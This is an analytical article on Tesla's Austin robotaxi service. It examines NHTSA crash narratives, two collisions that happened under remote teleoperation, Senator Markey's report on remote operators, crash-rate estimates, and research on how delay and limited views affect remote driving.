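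Markey's staff also found that Waymo was the only company with remote workers overseas, and the only one where a large share of remote workers had no US driver's license. They found that communication delays varied widely between companies and that no federal standard defines an acceptable delay. They cited the school bus case in questioning the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

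Markey's office seems to have been mistaken in attributing those assurances to "every company," because Steakley did not promise in her letter that a Tesla would reject unsafe guidance. She wrote only that remote actions take place within a "safety envelope," and the conditions she listed don't include a check for obstacles.

The report by Markey's staff called Tesla's failure to disclose how often its remote operators intervene "especially concerning" because they can drive the cars, at up to 10 mph, and because Tesla has a history of giving its products names such as Full Self-Driving. That driver-assistance software, used in customers' cars, still needs constant human supervision. The report said the public might reasonably suspect that Tesla's robotaxis were not truly autonomous and were "quietly relying" on remote operators.

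The first reason is stronger, because Tesla's product names are grounds for distrust but don't indicate how much its robotaxis depend on remote driving. The number of remote driving sessions and what happened in them would have been better evidence. Markey's staff had followed up with the companies for more information, and the report cites further correspondence with Motional, May Mobility, Nuro and Zoox, but none with Tesla. It doesn't mention either of the Austin crashes.

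## May 2026: what the seventeen released reports show

*Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, TechCrunch, May 15, 2026) reported that NHTSA's latest data described every crash Tesla had recorded on its robotaxi network. Electrek summarized all 17 crashes and explained that the descriptions became public because Tesla had refiled its older reports without the confidentiality claim.

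Tesla refiled the reports about two months before anyone noticed. The refiled reports that Platform Aeronaut reproduces all date from March 2026, and in one of them Tesla mentions working on the resubmission on March 20. The delay fits NHTSA's publishing schedule. According to NHTSA, each monthly release in 2023 covered reports received up to about a month earlier. On that schedule, a report filed on March 20 would miss the April release and appear in mid-May.

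So Tesla had begun to give up its secrecy before the *Washington Post* ruling of March 25, and the ruling can't have prompted the change. On March 26, after the change had begun, Steakley wrote to Markey that answering more of his questions would reveal trade secrets. Tesla also refiled the January barricade report in March, but only the month is public, so it may have done so before or after her letter.

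O'Kane wrote that it wasn't clear why Tesla had changed course. Tesla gives no reason in the notice it put at the top of each refiled narrative. It says there that the update makes no material changes to the facts and "only removes confidential or personally identifying information" so that the narrative can be public. Tesla may simply have meant that it dropped the confidentiality label, as Electrek understood it. Read literally, though, the notice means that Tesla removed some details, in which case NHTSA has fuller versions than the public does.

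### Errors in the coded fields

Tesla made mistakes while refiling. In an update on a September collision with a metal chain at 6 mph, it reported that air bags had deployed and that a tow truck had taken the car away. It then filed another update saying that neither had happened. Alvarez notes the same correction for the July fence crash.

Other codes are also doubtful. Tesla's report on a collision with a dog gives the car's speed as 27 mph and its movement as "Stopped". Two more reports list the Tesla as towed, one after its mirror touched a trailer hitch and one after a reversing car hit its side, but neither narrative mentions a tow. Given the error in the chain report, these codes may be wrong too, but Tesla hasn't corrected them in the versions Platform Aeronaut reproduces.

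The narratives also help explain why Tesla coded the operator in the barricade crash as "None." Tesla used the same code in at least ten other refiled reports, including some in which the ADS was driving and no remote operator was involved. All of those cars had a safety monitor aboard. When Tesla first reported one of the March 2026 crashes, in April, it chose "In-Vehicle (Commercial / Test)" for what seems to be the same arrangement. Tesla therefore seems to have used "None" routinely at the time, not specifically to hide the remote operator, though the code did hide that operator's involvement in the barricade crash.

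### Sorting the crashes

| What happened | Crashes | What the Tesla collided with |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit a stopped or creeping Tesla | 7 | Two SUVs, a pedicab, a motor scooter, a bus, a car and a pickup truck |
| A reversing car hit a moving Tesla | 1 | A car backing the wrong way out of a parking aisle |
| An animal ran into the Tesla's path | 1 | A dog |
| The ADS hit something stationary | 6 | A chain, a trailer hitch, a parked tow truck, a pole and two curbs |
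| A remote operator hit something stationary | 2 | A fence and a construction barricade |

In six of the seven crashes in the top row, the Tesla was stopped. Drivers behind it rolled or drove into it at red lights, a stop sign and a flashing yellow arrow. A pedicab in the bike lane clipped its mirror. A city bus turned right across its front and scraped its side with a bicycle rack.

The seventh is less clear-cut. The Tesla stopped to yield in a right-turn lane, then crept forward at up to 2 mph, and an SUV rear-ended it. Electrek blames the SUV driver but asks whether the ADS's hesitant driving makes such crashes more likely. The question is fair because a driver who sees the car ahead start to move may look left for traffic and assume it has gone. The narrative is too short to answer it.

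The dog crash was the fastest of the 17. The ADS slowed and steered left as the dog ran into the intersection, but the dog hit the front bumper and ended up in the path of a van. Tesla wrote that the dog was later seen running away from the street, then turning around and running back.

Two of the 17 crashes led to reported injuries. The fence crash caused a minor injury that didn't need hospital care, and after the creeping crash the safety monitor reported pain and sought a medical evaluation. Electrek counts 13 of the other crashes as property damage only and two as having no reported injury. Six of the 17 cars had passengers aboard, and Tesla reported no passenger injuries.

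All of this relies on Tesla's own accounts, and Tesla has an interest in how the crashes are described. Of the twelve filings that Platform Aeronaut reproduces, only the one on the bus crash lists an investigating agency, the Austin Police Department. The reports on rear-end collisions are easy to believe, since a car stopped at a red light is unlikely to be at fault. A slanted account would be harder to detect if both vehicles were moving, but they were in only a few of the 17 crashes.

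### What the ADS hit

The six collisions between the ADS and stationary things were slow and mostly trivial:

- In September 2025, the ADS turned left across two lanes of oncoming traffic into a parking lot and hit a metal chain at 6 mph.
- In October, it turned onto a residential street and its mirror struck the hitch of a dump trailer at 18 mph. The trailer was parked in a driveway, with the hitch sticking out into the street.
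- In December, a tire that uneven pavement had punctured touched a curb at about 17 mph.
- In January 2026, the ADS drove between a parked tow truck and a parked car, and its mirror hit the truck's bed at 4 mph.
- Also in January, it found an alley blocked, began to back out, and hit a wooden electrical pole at 1 mph.
- In the same month, it backed into an empty parking space and a rear tire hit the corner of a curb at 2 mph.

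(Alvarez dates the punctured tire to January. December is more likely, because CBS News reported that the five crashes newly published in February had happened in December and January, and the other four were all in January.)

Unlike the other five crashes, the tire crash started with the pavement, and the ADS responded much as it should, by slowing and trying to reach a minimal risk condition. In the other five, the only problem seems to have been that the ADS misjudged where an object was or failed to detect it. Electrek concludes that the system struggles with small or unusual obstacles, particularly in reverse, and suspects that radar and ultrasonic sensors would have helped. The chain and hitch crashes fit the conclusion about obstacles. A tow truck isn't a small obstacle, though, and the ADS seems to have misjudged the width of a gap in that crash. The suggestion about sensors is a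 guess, since Tesla didn't say in any narrative whether the ADS had detected the object.

O'Kane notes that NHTSA had recently closed an investigation into Teslas hitting parking lot chains, gates and bollards while using the company's driver-assistance software, and that Waymo issued a recall in 2025 over a similar problem.

A safety monitor was in the car each time and didn't prevent the collision. When the car was reversing at 1 or 2 mph, the monitor may not have been able to see the pole or the curb. Monitors may also have prevented other collisions, which the reports wouldn't show. Because the 17 reports describe how the ADS and a monitor performed together, they don't show how the ADS would have performed alone.

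### Mostly other people's fault, or mostly not

Electrek, which had criticized Tesla's redactions for months, concluded that most of the crashes weren't the fault of the ADS. Alvarez, who was more sympathetic to Tesla, calculated an average speed of 5.9 mph and complained that some outlets had turned a list of scrapes into a safety controversy. By the count above, a bare majority of the crashes, nine of 17, involved another road user or a dog running into the Tesla or its path.

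In the other eight crashes, a Tesla hit something that wasn't moving. No other driver contributed to them, so they are the best evidence in the release of how well the car and the people in charge of it can steer around obstacles. Two of the eight happened under remote driving.

Other companies' records give some idea of whether eight is a lot. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) analyzed 1,493 crashes for NHTSA from July 2021 to June 2025, almost entirely before Tesla's service began. The automated car was stopped in about 60% of crashes with the ADS engaged. In rear-end collisions, it was the car in front 97% of the time. Tesla's cars were also in front in all of their rear-end collisions, but they were stopped in only six of 17 crashes, or 35%.

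Wiacek also found that 10% of the crashes involving ordinary-sized vehicles were forward impacts with no other moving vehicle, mostly with stationary objects. Six of Tesla's 17 crashes roughly fit this description: those with the chain, the hitch, the tow truck, the dog, the fence and the barricade. NHTSA's analysts might have classified one or two of these differently, but the share would still be well above 10%.

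These are shares of crashes, though, not rates per mile, and a company can have a high share of such impacts simply because other drivers seldom run into its cars. Judging whether Tesla's cars hit things unusually often requires knowing how many miles they drove.

### The estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles

In February, before the narratives were public, Electrek estimated that the robotaxis had crashed once every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles. Grzelewski repeated the estimate in Fortune. Tesla's figure for human drivers was one crash per 229,000 miles, so the estimate made the robotaxis look about four times as crash-prone.

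Fourteen crashes are few enough for luck to matter. If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate, the number in any 800,000 miles follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how such counts vary by chance. With a true average of 7.65 crashes per 800,000 miles, a run of bad luck would still produce 14 or more about one time in 40. With a true average of 23.49, a run of good luck would produce 14 or fewer about as often. These averages are the two ends of a 95% interval:

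- 800,000 ÷ 23.49 ≈ 34,000 miles per crash
- 800,000 ÷ 7.65 ≈ 105,000 miles per crash

The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere in that range, but even the end most favorable to Tesla is less than half the human figure of 229,000 miles per crash. At the human rate, Tesla's cars would have had about 3.5 crashes in 800,000 miles, and 14 would hardly ever happen by chance. If the comparison is unfair to Tesla, the problem has to be in the mileage or in what counts as a crash.

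Grzelewski calls the 800,000 miles "paid miles." If that means miles with a customer in the car, the estimate includes crashes that happened between rides but not the miles driven then. Tesla stated in each narrative whether passengers were aboard, and only five of the 14 crashes happened with a passenger in the car. Counting only those five gives one crash per 160,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one per 69,000 miles to one per 493,000, a range that includes the human figure.

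Tesla may have meant something else by "paid", such as every mile its cars drove after it began charging for rides, in which case the original estimate would stand. The fourfold gap isn't a solid finding, because it could disappear depending on what Tesla meant.

Electrek's May article *Tesla Robotaxi’s ‘convenience issues’ are hiding the real safety bottleneck* takes its human baseline of 229,000 miles from Tesla's vehicle safety data and does not define a crash. Tesla had to report a robotaxi that touched a pole at 1 mph, but a person who does that in a parking lot usually doesn't report it. Police reports and insurance claims miss many such bumps, and a car's own sensors may not register them as collisions. Unless Tesla's human figure includes curb scrapes and clipped mirrors, it counts fewer kinds of events than the robotaxi figure, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.

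In seven of the 14 crashes, a Tesla hit something stationary, a rate of one per 114,000 miles. Counting only those crashes would exclude the ones other people caused, but the comparison with human drivers would still be unfair, because the human figure presumably includes collisions such as being rear-ended at a red light. The narratives would be more useful alongside a set of human crashes sorted in the same way, which Tesla hasn't published.

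Safety monitors have the opposite effect on the comparison. Any crashes they prevented would have raised the crash rate, and the human drivers in the baseline had no one beside them to intervene.

Waymo offers a fairer comparison in one respect, because it reports to NHTSA under the same order. TechSpot divided Waymo's 125 million driverless miles by its 1,267 reported crashes and got one crash per 98,600 miles. Tesla's figure is one per 57,000 miles, but its range of 34,000 to 105,000 just includes Waymo's figure, so 14 crashes are too few to show with much confidence that Tesla's cars crashed more often. Waymo's cars had nobody in them to intervene, and they drove more than 150 times as far.

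Electrek's May article repeated the 57,000-mile figure alongside a newer total of 15 crashes, though the cars had driven many more miles since February. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a later critical analysis from November, found that robotaxi crashes had been increasing faster than miles driven.

### A small service with long waits

Tesla's crash total was low partly because it ran so few cars. Reuters' *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026), published three days before the narratives became public, cites a presentation by Austin officials that put Tesla's fleet in the city at about 50 vehicles. Waymo had more than 250 there. Tesla had expanded to Dallas and Houston in April, and Electrek reported that 25 Tesla cars were running without a safety monitor across all three cities.

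None of the 17 crashes involved one of those driverless cars. According to Reuters, some Austin cars still had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat in May, and Tesla hadn't said how many.

A Reuters reporter in Austin checked the wait for a Tesla robotaxi eight times a day for three weeks in April. The wait was over 15 minutes in about half the checks and at least 25 minutes in more than a quarter. No car was available in 27% of the checks. In Dallas, another reporter needed nearly two hours to make a five-mile trip that normally takes 20 minutes, and the car left him a 15-minute walk from City Hall. A support agent said the area was restricted and added, "We're still in the beta version."

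On a different Dallas ride, the car failed four times to make a left turn in front of a freeway off-ramp, going straight and circling the block instead. The reporter described the problem to a remote attendant, and soon afterward the car made the turn. Reuters doesn't say whether the attendant intervened. If the attendant did, this was one of the remote sessions missing from NHTSA's data.

On Tesla's earnings call on April 22, Musk attributed the slow growth to "rigorous validation, making sure things are completely safe," and said Tesla didn't want a single accidental injury. In July 2025 he had predicted that the service would reach half the US population by the end of that year. By April 2026 he was predicting "a dozen or so states" by the end of 2026.

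Electrek went further and argued that the waits, the avoidance of expressways and the distant drop-offs were symptoms of a system too unsafe to expand. It reasoned that doubling the miles would double the crashes. That is true of any fleet with a constant crash rate, including a very safe one, and the article doesn't show that Tesla kept its cars off the Dallas expressway because the system was too unsafe. O'Kane wrote more cautiously that the details in the narratives "may help explain" why Tesla was expanding so slowly.

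William White, the police lieutenant who oversees autonomous-vehicle safety in Austin, told Reuters that Tesla had had no major crashes and no traffic citations in the city. He complained, however, that the cars consistently drove 5 mph over the speed limit on test rides in 2025. Tesla defended this as safer than holding up traffic.

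## The two Austin crashes under remote control

### The metal fence, July 2025

Shortly after the Austin service opened, a robotaxi stopped on the right side of a street. The safety monitor, the only person on board, asked for support because the automated driving system wasn't moving the car forward. A teleoperator took over. Tesla wrote in its narrative, quoted in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, that the teleoperator "gradually increased vehicle speed" and turned "toward the left side of the street." The car then went up the curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.

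Tesla didn't explain what had kept the ADS from moving, or why the operator steered left. The operator may have been driving around something or turning the car around, and straightened the wheel too late. The car hit only the fence, but it had to cross the street to reach the far curb, which probably took several seconds at that speed. If the street was two-way, the car crossed the oncoming lane, and there is often a sidewalk beyond a city curb.

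Tesla recorded a minor injury, but NHTSA's form has no field for who was hurt. WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved* reports that the injured person was the safety monitor, the only person in the car. The injury code rules out hospitalization but doesn't show whether the monitor saw a doctor.

In the coded fields, Tesla recorded the ADS as engaged and did not indicate a remote operator. Electrek (2026) found that Tesla chose "Remote (Commercial / Test)" as the driver type in only one of 22 ADS crash reports, which was for a later crash in Houston.

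### The construction barricade, January 2026

NHTSA report 13781-14043 covers the second crash. Platform Aeronaut reproduces the version Tesla refiled in March 2026, which gives the time as 03:44. NHTSA asks for local time on a 24-hour clock, so the street would have been dark apart from any street lighting. The weather was clear.

The ADS was driving straight along a street when the monitor asked for help with navigation. Once the car had stopped, a teleoperator took over, continued straight and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. The impact scraped the front-left fender and tire. Tesla reported no injuries, no air bag deployment and no tow, and again no passengers were aboard.

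In July the car was already stuck when the monitor asked for help, but in January the ADS was still driving. The monitor may have seen the construction site ahead and doubted that the ADS could handle it. Tesla didn't explain what stopped the car. The ADS may have correctly stopped because it detected the barricade, which the operator then drove into. But the ADS may also have stopped for an unrelated reason, or the monitor or operator may have stopped the car.

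Several of Tesla's coded entries fit awkwardly with its own narrative:

| Field | Tesla's entry | Tesla's narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Driver / operator type | None | A teleoperator was driving, with a safety monitor aboard |
| Engagement | ADS, "Verified Engaged" | The teleoperator had taken over control |
| Car's movement before the crash | Lane / Road Departure | The car went straight |
| Within ODD | Yes | The monitor had asked for help with navigation |

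The entry for the car's movement may be correct. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), the agency's guide to the older form, defines a lane or road departure as leaving the original lane of travel. A car can do that while going straight if the construction shifts the lane to one side. The damage to the front-left corner could have come from hitting a barricade that closed off part of the lane from the left, or from drifting left under an operator who thought the car was going straight.

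Tesla answered "Yes" to the ODD question, meaning that the car was within the conditions its ADS was designed for from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Tesla therefore considered that the ADS should be able to drive on this street on a clear night, although the monitor thought it needed help.

The engagement code covers the same 30 seconds, so if the ADS disengaged when the operator took over, the operator had been driving for less than 30 seconds when the car hit the barricade. A car moving at a steady 9 mph covers about 400 feet in that time, and this one started from a stop, so the crash probably happened within a block of the takeover. But Tesla may count the ADS as engaged even while an operator drives, perhaps because the operator's commands pass through it. Tesla's wording doesn't settle this, because in the fence narrative it uses the software's name for the whole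 car, writing that the teleoperator turned "the Tesla ADS" left.

The codes led to errors in at least one public database. In March 2026, while the narrative was still secret, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, listed what appears to be the barricade crash in its AI incident monitor. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi AI System Involved in Multiple Low-Speed Crashes* (2026) described a Model Y that hit a fixed object at 9 mph with the autonomous system engaged. It also described all 15 of Tesla's crashes as having "involved the AI system" and reported no injuries, although two people had been hurt in July 2025.

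### The crashes and Tesla's stated conditions

Two months after the barricade crash, Steakley told Markey the conditions under which Tesla lets an operator drive. Some of those conditions may not have been in effect when the crashes happened, so a crash outside them doesn't prove that an operator broke a rule.

| Condition in Tesla's letter | Fence crash | Barricade crash |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS or a rider requests help | The safety monitor requested it | The safety monitor requested it |
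| The car is moving at 2 mph or less at takeover | Stopped | Stopped |
| The operator drives at no more than 10 mph | 8 mph | About 9 mph |
| The operator has tried every other intervention | No other attempt described | No other attempt described |
| The system has checked the connection and the car's health | No check described | No check described |

Both crashes happened even though the two conditions on speed were met. The operators were driving at 8 or 9 mph, close to the maximum, one just after taking over a car that wouldn't move and the other near a construction site in the dark. Neither situation obviously called for that speed, and Tesla described no lower speed limit for tight spaces.

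The request for help is a clearer mismatch. In Steakley's account, a request from the ADS permits the operator to change the car's path, but a request from a rider does not. A safety monitor might count as a rider, since the monitor sits in the car. In both crashes, a person asked for help and an operator ended up driving. The ADS may also have sent a request, but Tesla didn't mention one. The simplest explanation is that monitors had a separate way of calling for help, which Tesla left out of its letter.

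It's harder to judge whether remote driving was the last resort. For a car that won't pull away, the obvious remedies on Tesla's list would be to nudge it forward, change its next waypoint or reboot its systems. The operator in July may have tried all three. In January, the operator could have sent the ADS a path around the construction. Tesla described no such attempts, but its narratives are very short. Its account of the barricade crash is 70 words, or about 450 characters, in a field that holds 4,000 according to NHTSA's older guide.

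Tesla's stated reason for remote driving is that a car urgently needs to be moved, but it isn't clear that either of these cars did. The July car had stopped at the side of the street, which doesn't sound especially dangerous, although it could have been blocking a driveway or a lane. The January car had stopped somewhere near a construction site at an hour when there was probably little traffic. If the monitor could have moved to the driver's seat and driven the car, Tesla had little reason to drive it remotely, unless it wanted to practice for when nobody would be aboard.

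### What Tesla hasn't explained

Tesla hasn't disclosed what either operator could see. An operator looking at a forward camera might have seen the street ahead clearly but not the car's front-left corner, which hit the barricade. The fence may have been outside the main view until the car had turned toward it. Tesla also hasn't disclosed the delay between the cars and the operators, or whether the connection got worse during either drive.

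It is also unclear why the cars didn't brake for the obstacles on their own. Automatic braking may have been off during remote driving, it may have been on and failed to detect a fence and a barricade, or the operators may have overridden it. If Tesla had switched the braking off, it could switch it back on, perhaps with a way for the operator to override a false alarm. If the car couldn't detect the objects, the same weakness would affect the ADS when it drives alone, and the collisions with a chain and a trailer hitch make that a reasonable worry. The engagement code would help if its meaning were clear, because an ADS that was still running at impact either missed the obstacle or had no authority to stop for it.

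The safety monitors didn't stop the cars either. In an earlier article, Electrek described Tesla's monitors as riding with "a finger on a kill switch." If that was true in these two cars, the monitors may have reacted too late, or the switch may have stopped the ADS without cutting off the remote operator. The monitors may also have trusted the operator, since someone who has just asked for help has some reason to assume that an odd left turn is intentional.

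How much blame the monitors deserve depends partly on where they sat. WIRED reported that they were in the passenger seat in both crashes, where they would have had no brake pedal. Other outlets reported that they were behind the wheel, which would make it much harder to understand how one of them let the car cross a street and climb a curb.

Tesla hasn't disclosed what it changed after either crash. Under the general procedures Steakley described, Tesla tests operators for drugs and alcohol after accidents, and it takes an operator off duty for coaching if an audit of a help request exposes a gap in the operator's knowledge. She didn't say whether Tesla did either of these things in Austin. Tesla might have added some of the conditions in her letter after the fence crash. If the 10 mph limit was one of them, it wasn't yet in force when the July operator stayed below that speed.

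Tesla should be able to answer most of these questions from its logs of remote sessions, and the monitors could describe what happened inside the cars.

### Minor scrapes or a weak backup

The damage was small. One car scraped a fender and a tire, and the other hit a fence at about the speed of a slow bicycle. EVwire stressed that none of the 17 crashes caused a major injury. In April 2026, Musk called Tesla's approach to expanding the service "very cautious". Keeping employees in the cars while the company learned how to rescue the cars fits that description. On this view, the test program was meant to find mistakes like these two crashes.

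That summer, Tesla's head of AI told investors that the robotaxi program had an "impeccable safety record" with "zero notable incidents," according to Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxi' rams through bollards weeks after 'impeccable' claim* (2026). That is hard to accept for the fence crash, in which one Tesla employee drove a car across a street and over a curb, and another was hurt. The barricade crash fits the description better.

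Electrek took the opposite view when the narratives came out, calling it "a real problem" if the ADS can't handle tricky situations and operators crash the cars when they step in. The argument is persuasive because remote driving is supposed to be the last option. Unless an operator who takes over a stopped car is more reliable than the system that got stuck, the car would be safer left where it is until someone arrives. As far as anyone can tell from Tesla's accounts, leaving the car stopped would have been safer in both of these cases.

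Nobody outside Tesla can calculate how often rescues end in a crash without knowing how many there were, but the crash counts allow a rough comparison by distance. Of the eight crashes in which a Tesla hit something stationary, two happened under remote driving and six under the ADS. If operators and the ADS were equally likely to hit things per mile, operators would have driven about a quarter of the fleet's miles. That would be about 200,000 miles, based on Electrek's February estimate of 800,000 in total. At 10 mph or less, driving that far would take at least 20,000 hours. The service had existed for fewer than 6,000 hours, so operators would have had to keep more than three cars moving day and night.

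That is inconsistent with remote driving being used in "rare cases." The mileage is an estimate and two crashes are a very small sample, but neither limitation is large enough to explain the difference. Tesla's cars almost certainly hit stationary objects far more often per mile under remote driving than under the ADS.

This comparison disadvantages the operators, though, because they take over when a car is already in difficulty, while the ADS drives most of its miles on ordinary streets. A car is more likely to hit something while passing a construction site than over the same distance on an open road. Collisions per takeover would be a fairer measure.

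The benign reading also depends partly on treating the first crash, which happened within weeks of the launch, as a beginner's mistake. The second crash came six months later and followed much the same course: a monitor asked for help, an operator took over a stopped car, and the car hit a large stationary object at nearly the maximum speed. The two operators' errors may have had unrelated causes, but any changes Tesla made after the fence crash didn't prevent the second one.

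Removing the monitors would change the risk in a way that these two crashes don't show. In both, a person in the car recognized the problem and called for help, and in January the monitor did so while the ADS was still driving. With nobody from Tesla aboard, the ADS would have to detect the problem itself, or a passenger would have to call for help.

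## Why driving a car from a distance is hard

A remote operator drives using slightly delayed camera images and can't feel the car accelerate, brake or touch a curb. Researchers have measured how these handicaps affect driving. Their experiments make some explanations of the Austin crashes more likely than others, but can't establish the cause.

### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a barricade comes into view ahead of a remotely driven car. A camera records it, and the car's encoder compresses the video enough to send over a cellular network. A modem transmits the video to the operations center, where a computer decompresses and displays it. The operator sees the barricade and presses a brake pedal. That command goes back over the network to the car's computer, which passes it to the actuators, the devices that work the brakes.

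Every step adds delay, or latency, and the operator's reaction time adds more. According to *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025), the delay makes the operator misjudge where the car is, and then the operator's response reaches the car late.

Video from the car can take far longer to arrive than the commands sent to it. *Design, Implementation, and Empirical Validation of a Framework for Remote Car Driving* describes a test with a Toyota Prius on a British 4G network. Joystick commands reached the car in about 32 milliseconds (ms), while the video took 648 ms, or 563 ms at a lower resolution. The researchers concluded from their trials that the video delay had to be less than 250 ms.

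A newer network doesn't remove all of the delay, because some of it comes from the car. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found in a 5G trial that the combined delay from the network and the steering system was usually low but could reach 750 ms. The researchers considered their car safe to drive at less than 20 km/h (about 12 mph). Tesla's limit of 10 mph is slightly stricter.

Vay, which sells remote driving, has published details of the equipment it uses in Las Vegas. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) describes a station with three screens, a steering wheel and pedals. Microphones on the car send traffic noise to the driver's headset. The screens show the current delay and draw the car's expected path over the video, with a one-meter margin on each side.

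Much less is public about Tesla's station. Tesla builds the Model Y without lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, so its operators depend on cameras to judge how far away things are.

### How much delay is too much

Senator Edward J. Markey's office wrote that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It cited a 2019 driving-simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, in which 28 people drove through several scenarios with different delays. Their driving was already worse at about 300 ms. This result doesn't show that a 300 ms delay is dangerous or that shorter delays are safe.

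In a December 2025 study of shorter delays, Musicant and colleagues had 29 students drive through a simulated city with pedestrians, traffic lights and cars to overtake, at delays of 50 and 150 ms. The longer delay didn't significantly affect how long the students took, how hard they braked or how demanding they found the driving. But six of the 58 drives at 150 ms ended in a crash, and none did at 50 ms. That difference could be due to chance, though an experiment this small could also miss a real increase.

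Half of the drives at 150 ms used a predictive display, which showed where the car should be by now, but it didn't help. Such displays did help in earlier experiments with delays of 500 or 700 ms, which Musicant and colleagues review. In one of those experiments, a 500 ms delay made drivers slow down by 30% and stray about two and a half times as far from their path. In another, on a simulated highway, performance became significantly worse at 250 ms but not at 150 ms.

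The evidence is mixed on whether a variable delay is worse than a constant one. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which remote drivers coped better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. But in the 2019 simulator study, variable delay didn't consistently make driving worse.

Markey's office published the following delays, most of them averages for one direction:

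| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centers | 150 ms | Not listed |
| Waymo, overseas centers | 250 ms | Not listed |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not listed |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to operator, 80 ms back | Not listed |
| Zoox | Not listed | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

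These figures aren't directly comparable with the 300 ms from the simulator. A remote driver has to wait for both the video and the car's response, so the delays in the two directions add up. Motional's total would be 380 ms, which would be a concern if its staff drove the cars remotely, but the staff only advise the cars. Markey's office acknowledged that no research had identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

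When a remote operator advises the car, the acceptable delay depends on the question. A half-second delay adds little risk if the operator is confirming that a parked van isn't going to move, but it is risky if the operator is confirming that a gap in traffic is clear.

### Stopping from 9 mph

At 9 mph, the speed of the barricade crash, a car travels 4.0 meters during each second of delay. A driver in the car who takes one second to react travels 4.0 meters before braking. Braking at a moderate 3 m/s² takes another 4.0² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 2.7 meters, so the car stops in about 6.7 meters.

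If a remote operator has the same reactions but a total delay of 0.3 seconds, the car travels an extra 0.3 × 4.0 = 1.2 meters and stops in about 7.9 meters. If the operator recognized a barricade from 15 meters away, the car would stop with about 7 meters to spare. Delay alone would cause the collision from that distance only if it were more than two seconds, which would be a failing connection rather than ordinary latency.

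Delay matters more when the operator is steering close to something. If a correction takes effect 1.2 meters late, the car can clip a corner or climb a curb. One of the Austin cars scraped its front-left corner and the other was turning, so an ordinary delay might have contributed to either crash. But it doesn't necessarily explain why a car hit a fixed object at such a low speed, unless the operator noticed the object very late.

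The operator can also compensate for delay by driving more slowly. At 5 mph, with the same 0.3-second delay, the car stops in about 3.7 meters, little more than half the distance a driver in the car needs at 9 mph.

### Limited views and misjudged distances

People driving remotely can hit stationary objects at very low speed even when the video arrives almost immediately. In *Revisiting Direct Control*, Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) had 18 people remotely drive a car-sized electric vehicle around a parking-lot course. The drivers had to park between cones, make a tight turn, weave around obstacles and stop at a line. The video link added at most 25 ms of delay, but the researchers didn't measure the total delay.

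The participants hit obstacles about 1.5 times per lap when they used only the cameras. The course was about 40 meters long and 10 meters wide, and a lap took roughly two and a half minutes, so they were mostly driving very slowly.

The researchers also added an overhead view made from lidar data. Participants then stopped an average of 27 cm from the line, compared with 45 cm on cameras alone. Kuczma and colleagues attribute this to ordinary camera images compressing depth, which makes distances hard to judge. However, the difference in stopping accuracy wasn't statistically significant, and the lidar view didn't reduce collisions.

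Tesla's trained operators should do better than these participants, who were mostly students with little or no experience of remote driving. The course was also deliberately tight. The experiment is still the closest match to the Austin crashes, and it makes it plausible that a limited view or a misjudged distance explains both crashes. Tesla's crash reports don't contain enough detail to confirm either explanation.

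Even with three screens covering about 180 degrees, drivers in *Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver* found their vision slightly limited compared with sitting in a vehicle. Researchers have not settled where to put the cameras. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle* describes two studies with opposite findings on how people judge distance when the camera is below a driver's normal eye level.

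Remote drivers also can't feel the car move. In *A Motion for No Motion*, Schippers, Schrank and colleagues (2025) tested whether restoring that feeling would help. Participants drove a real vehicle at low speed in three ways: from inside it, from a remote station that reproduced its movements, and from the same station without the movements. The German Aerospace Center (DLR), which took part in the research, reports in its summary, *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025), that people drove significantly worse remotely and that reproducing the vehicle's movements made no measurable difference.

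*A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) reports that remote drivers went faster and accelerated harder than drivers in the vehicle, and that the two groups differed widely in how successfully they completed the tasks. The remote drivers may have gone faster because a screen gives a weaker sense of speed. That could be relevant to Austin, where both operators drove close to Tesla's maximum.

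### What practice can fix

Experience on public roads is more encouraging. Hans and Adamy analyzed 14,292 km (about 8,880 miles) of driving in Las Vegas by 25 of Vay's trainee remote drivers, who always had a safety driver in the car. The safety drivers had to correct the trainees' mistakes 183 times, or about once every 49 miles. The researchers rated only two of those mistakes as having a significant chance of damaging the car.

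The trainees made the most mistakes in their first 200 km. They braked late for signs and didn't react in time to other road users. After about 400 to 500 km, further practice made little difference.

Vay's results are more relevant to trained operators than the parking-lot experiment is, but Vay chose easier conditions than Tesla did. It drove only in daylight, without rain, and on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less, while the barricade crash happened before 4 a.m. Vay also has an interest in showing that remote driving is safe, and its figures leave out interventions for technical failures.

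In a survey of 19 experienced remote drivers at Vay, 11 named braking as a challenge, mainly because they couldn't feel the car slow down and had trouble judging distance and speed. Some found it hard to pull away smoothly, and one said it can be "easy to forget how quick EVs accelerate." Tesla's robotaxis are also electric, though Tesla wrote that the operator in the fence crash increased speed gradually.

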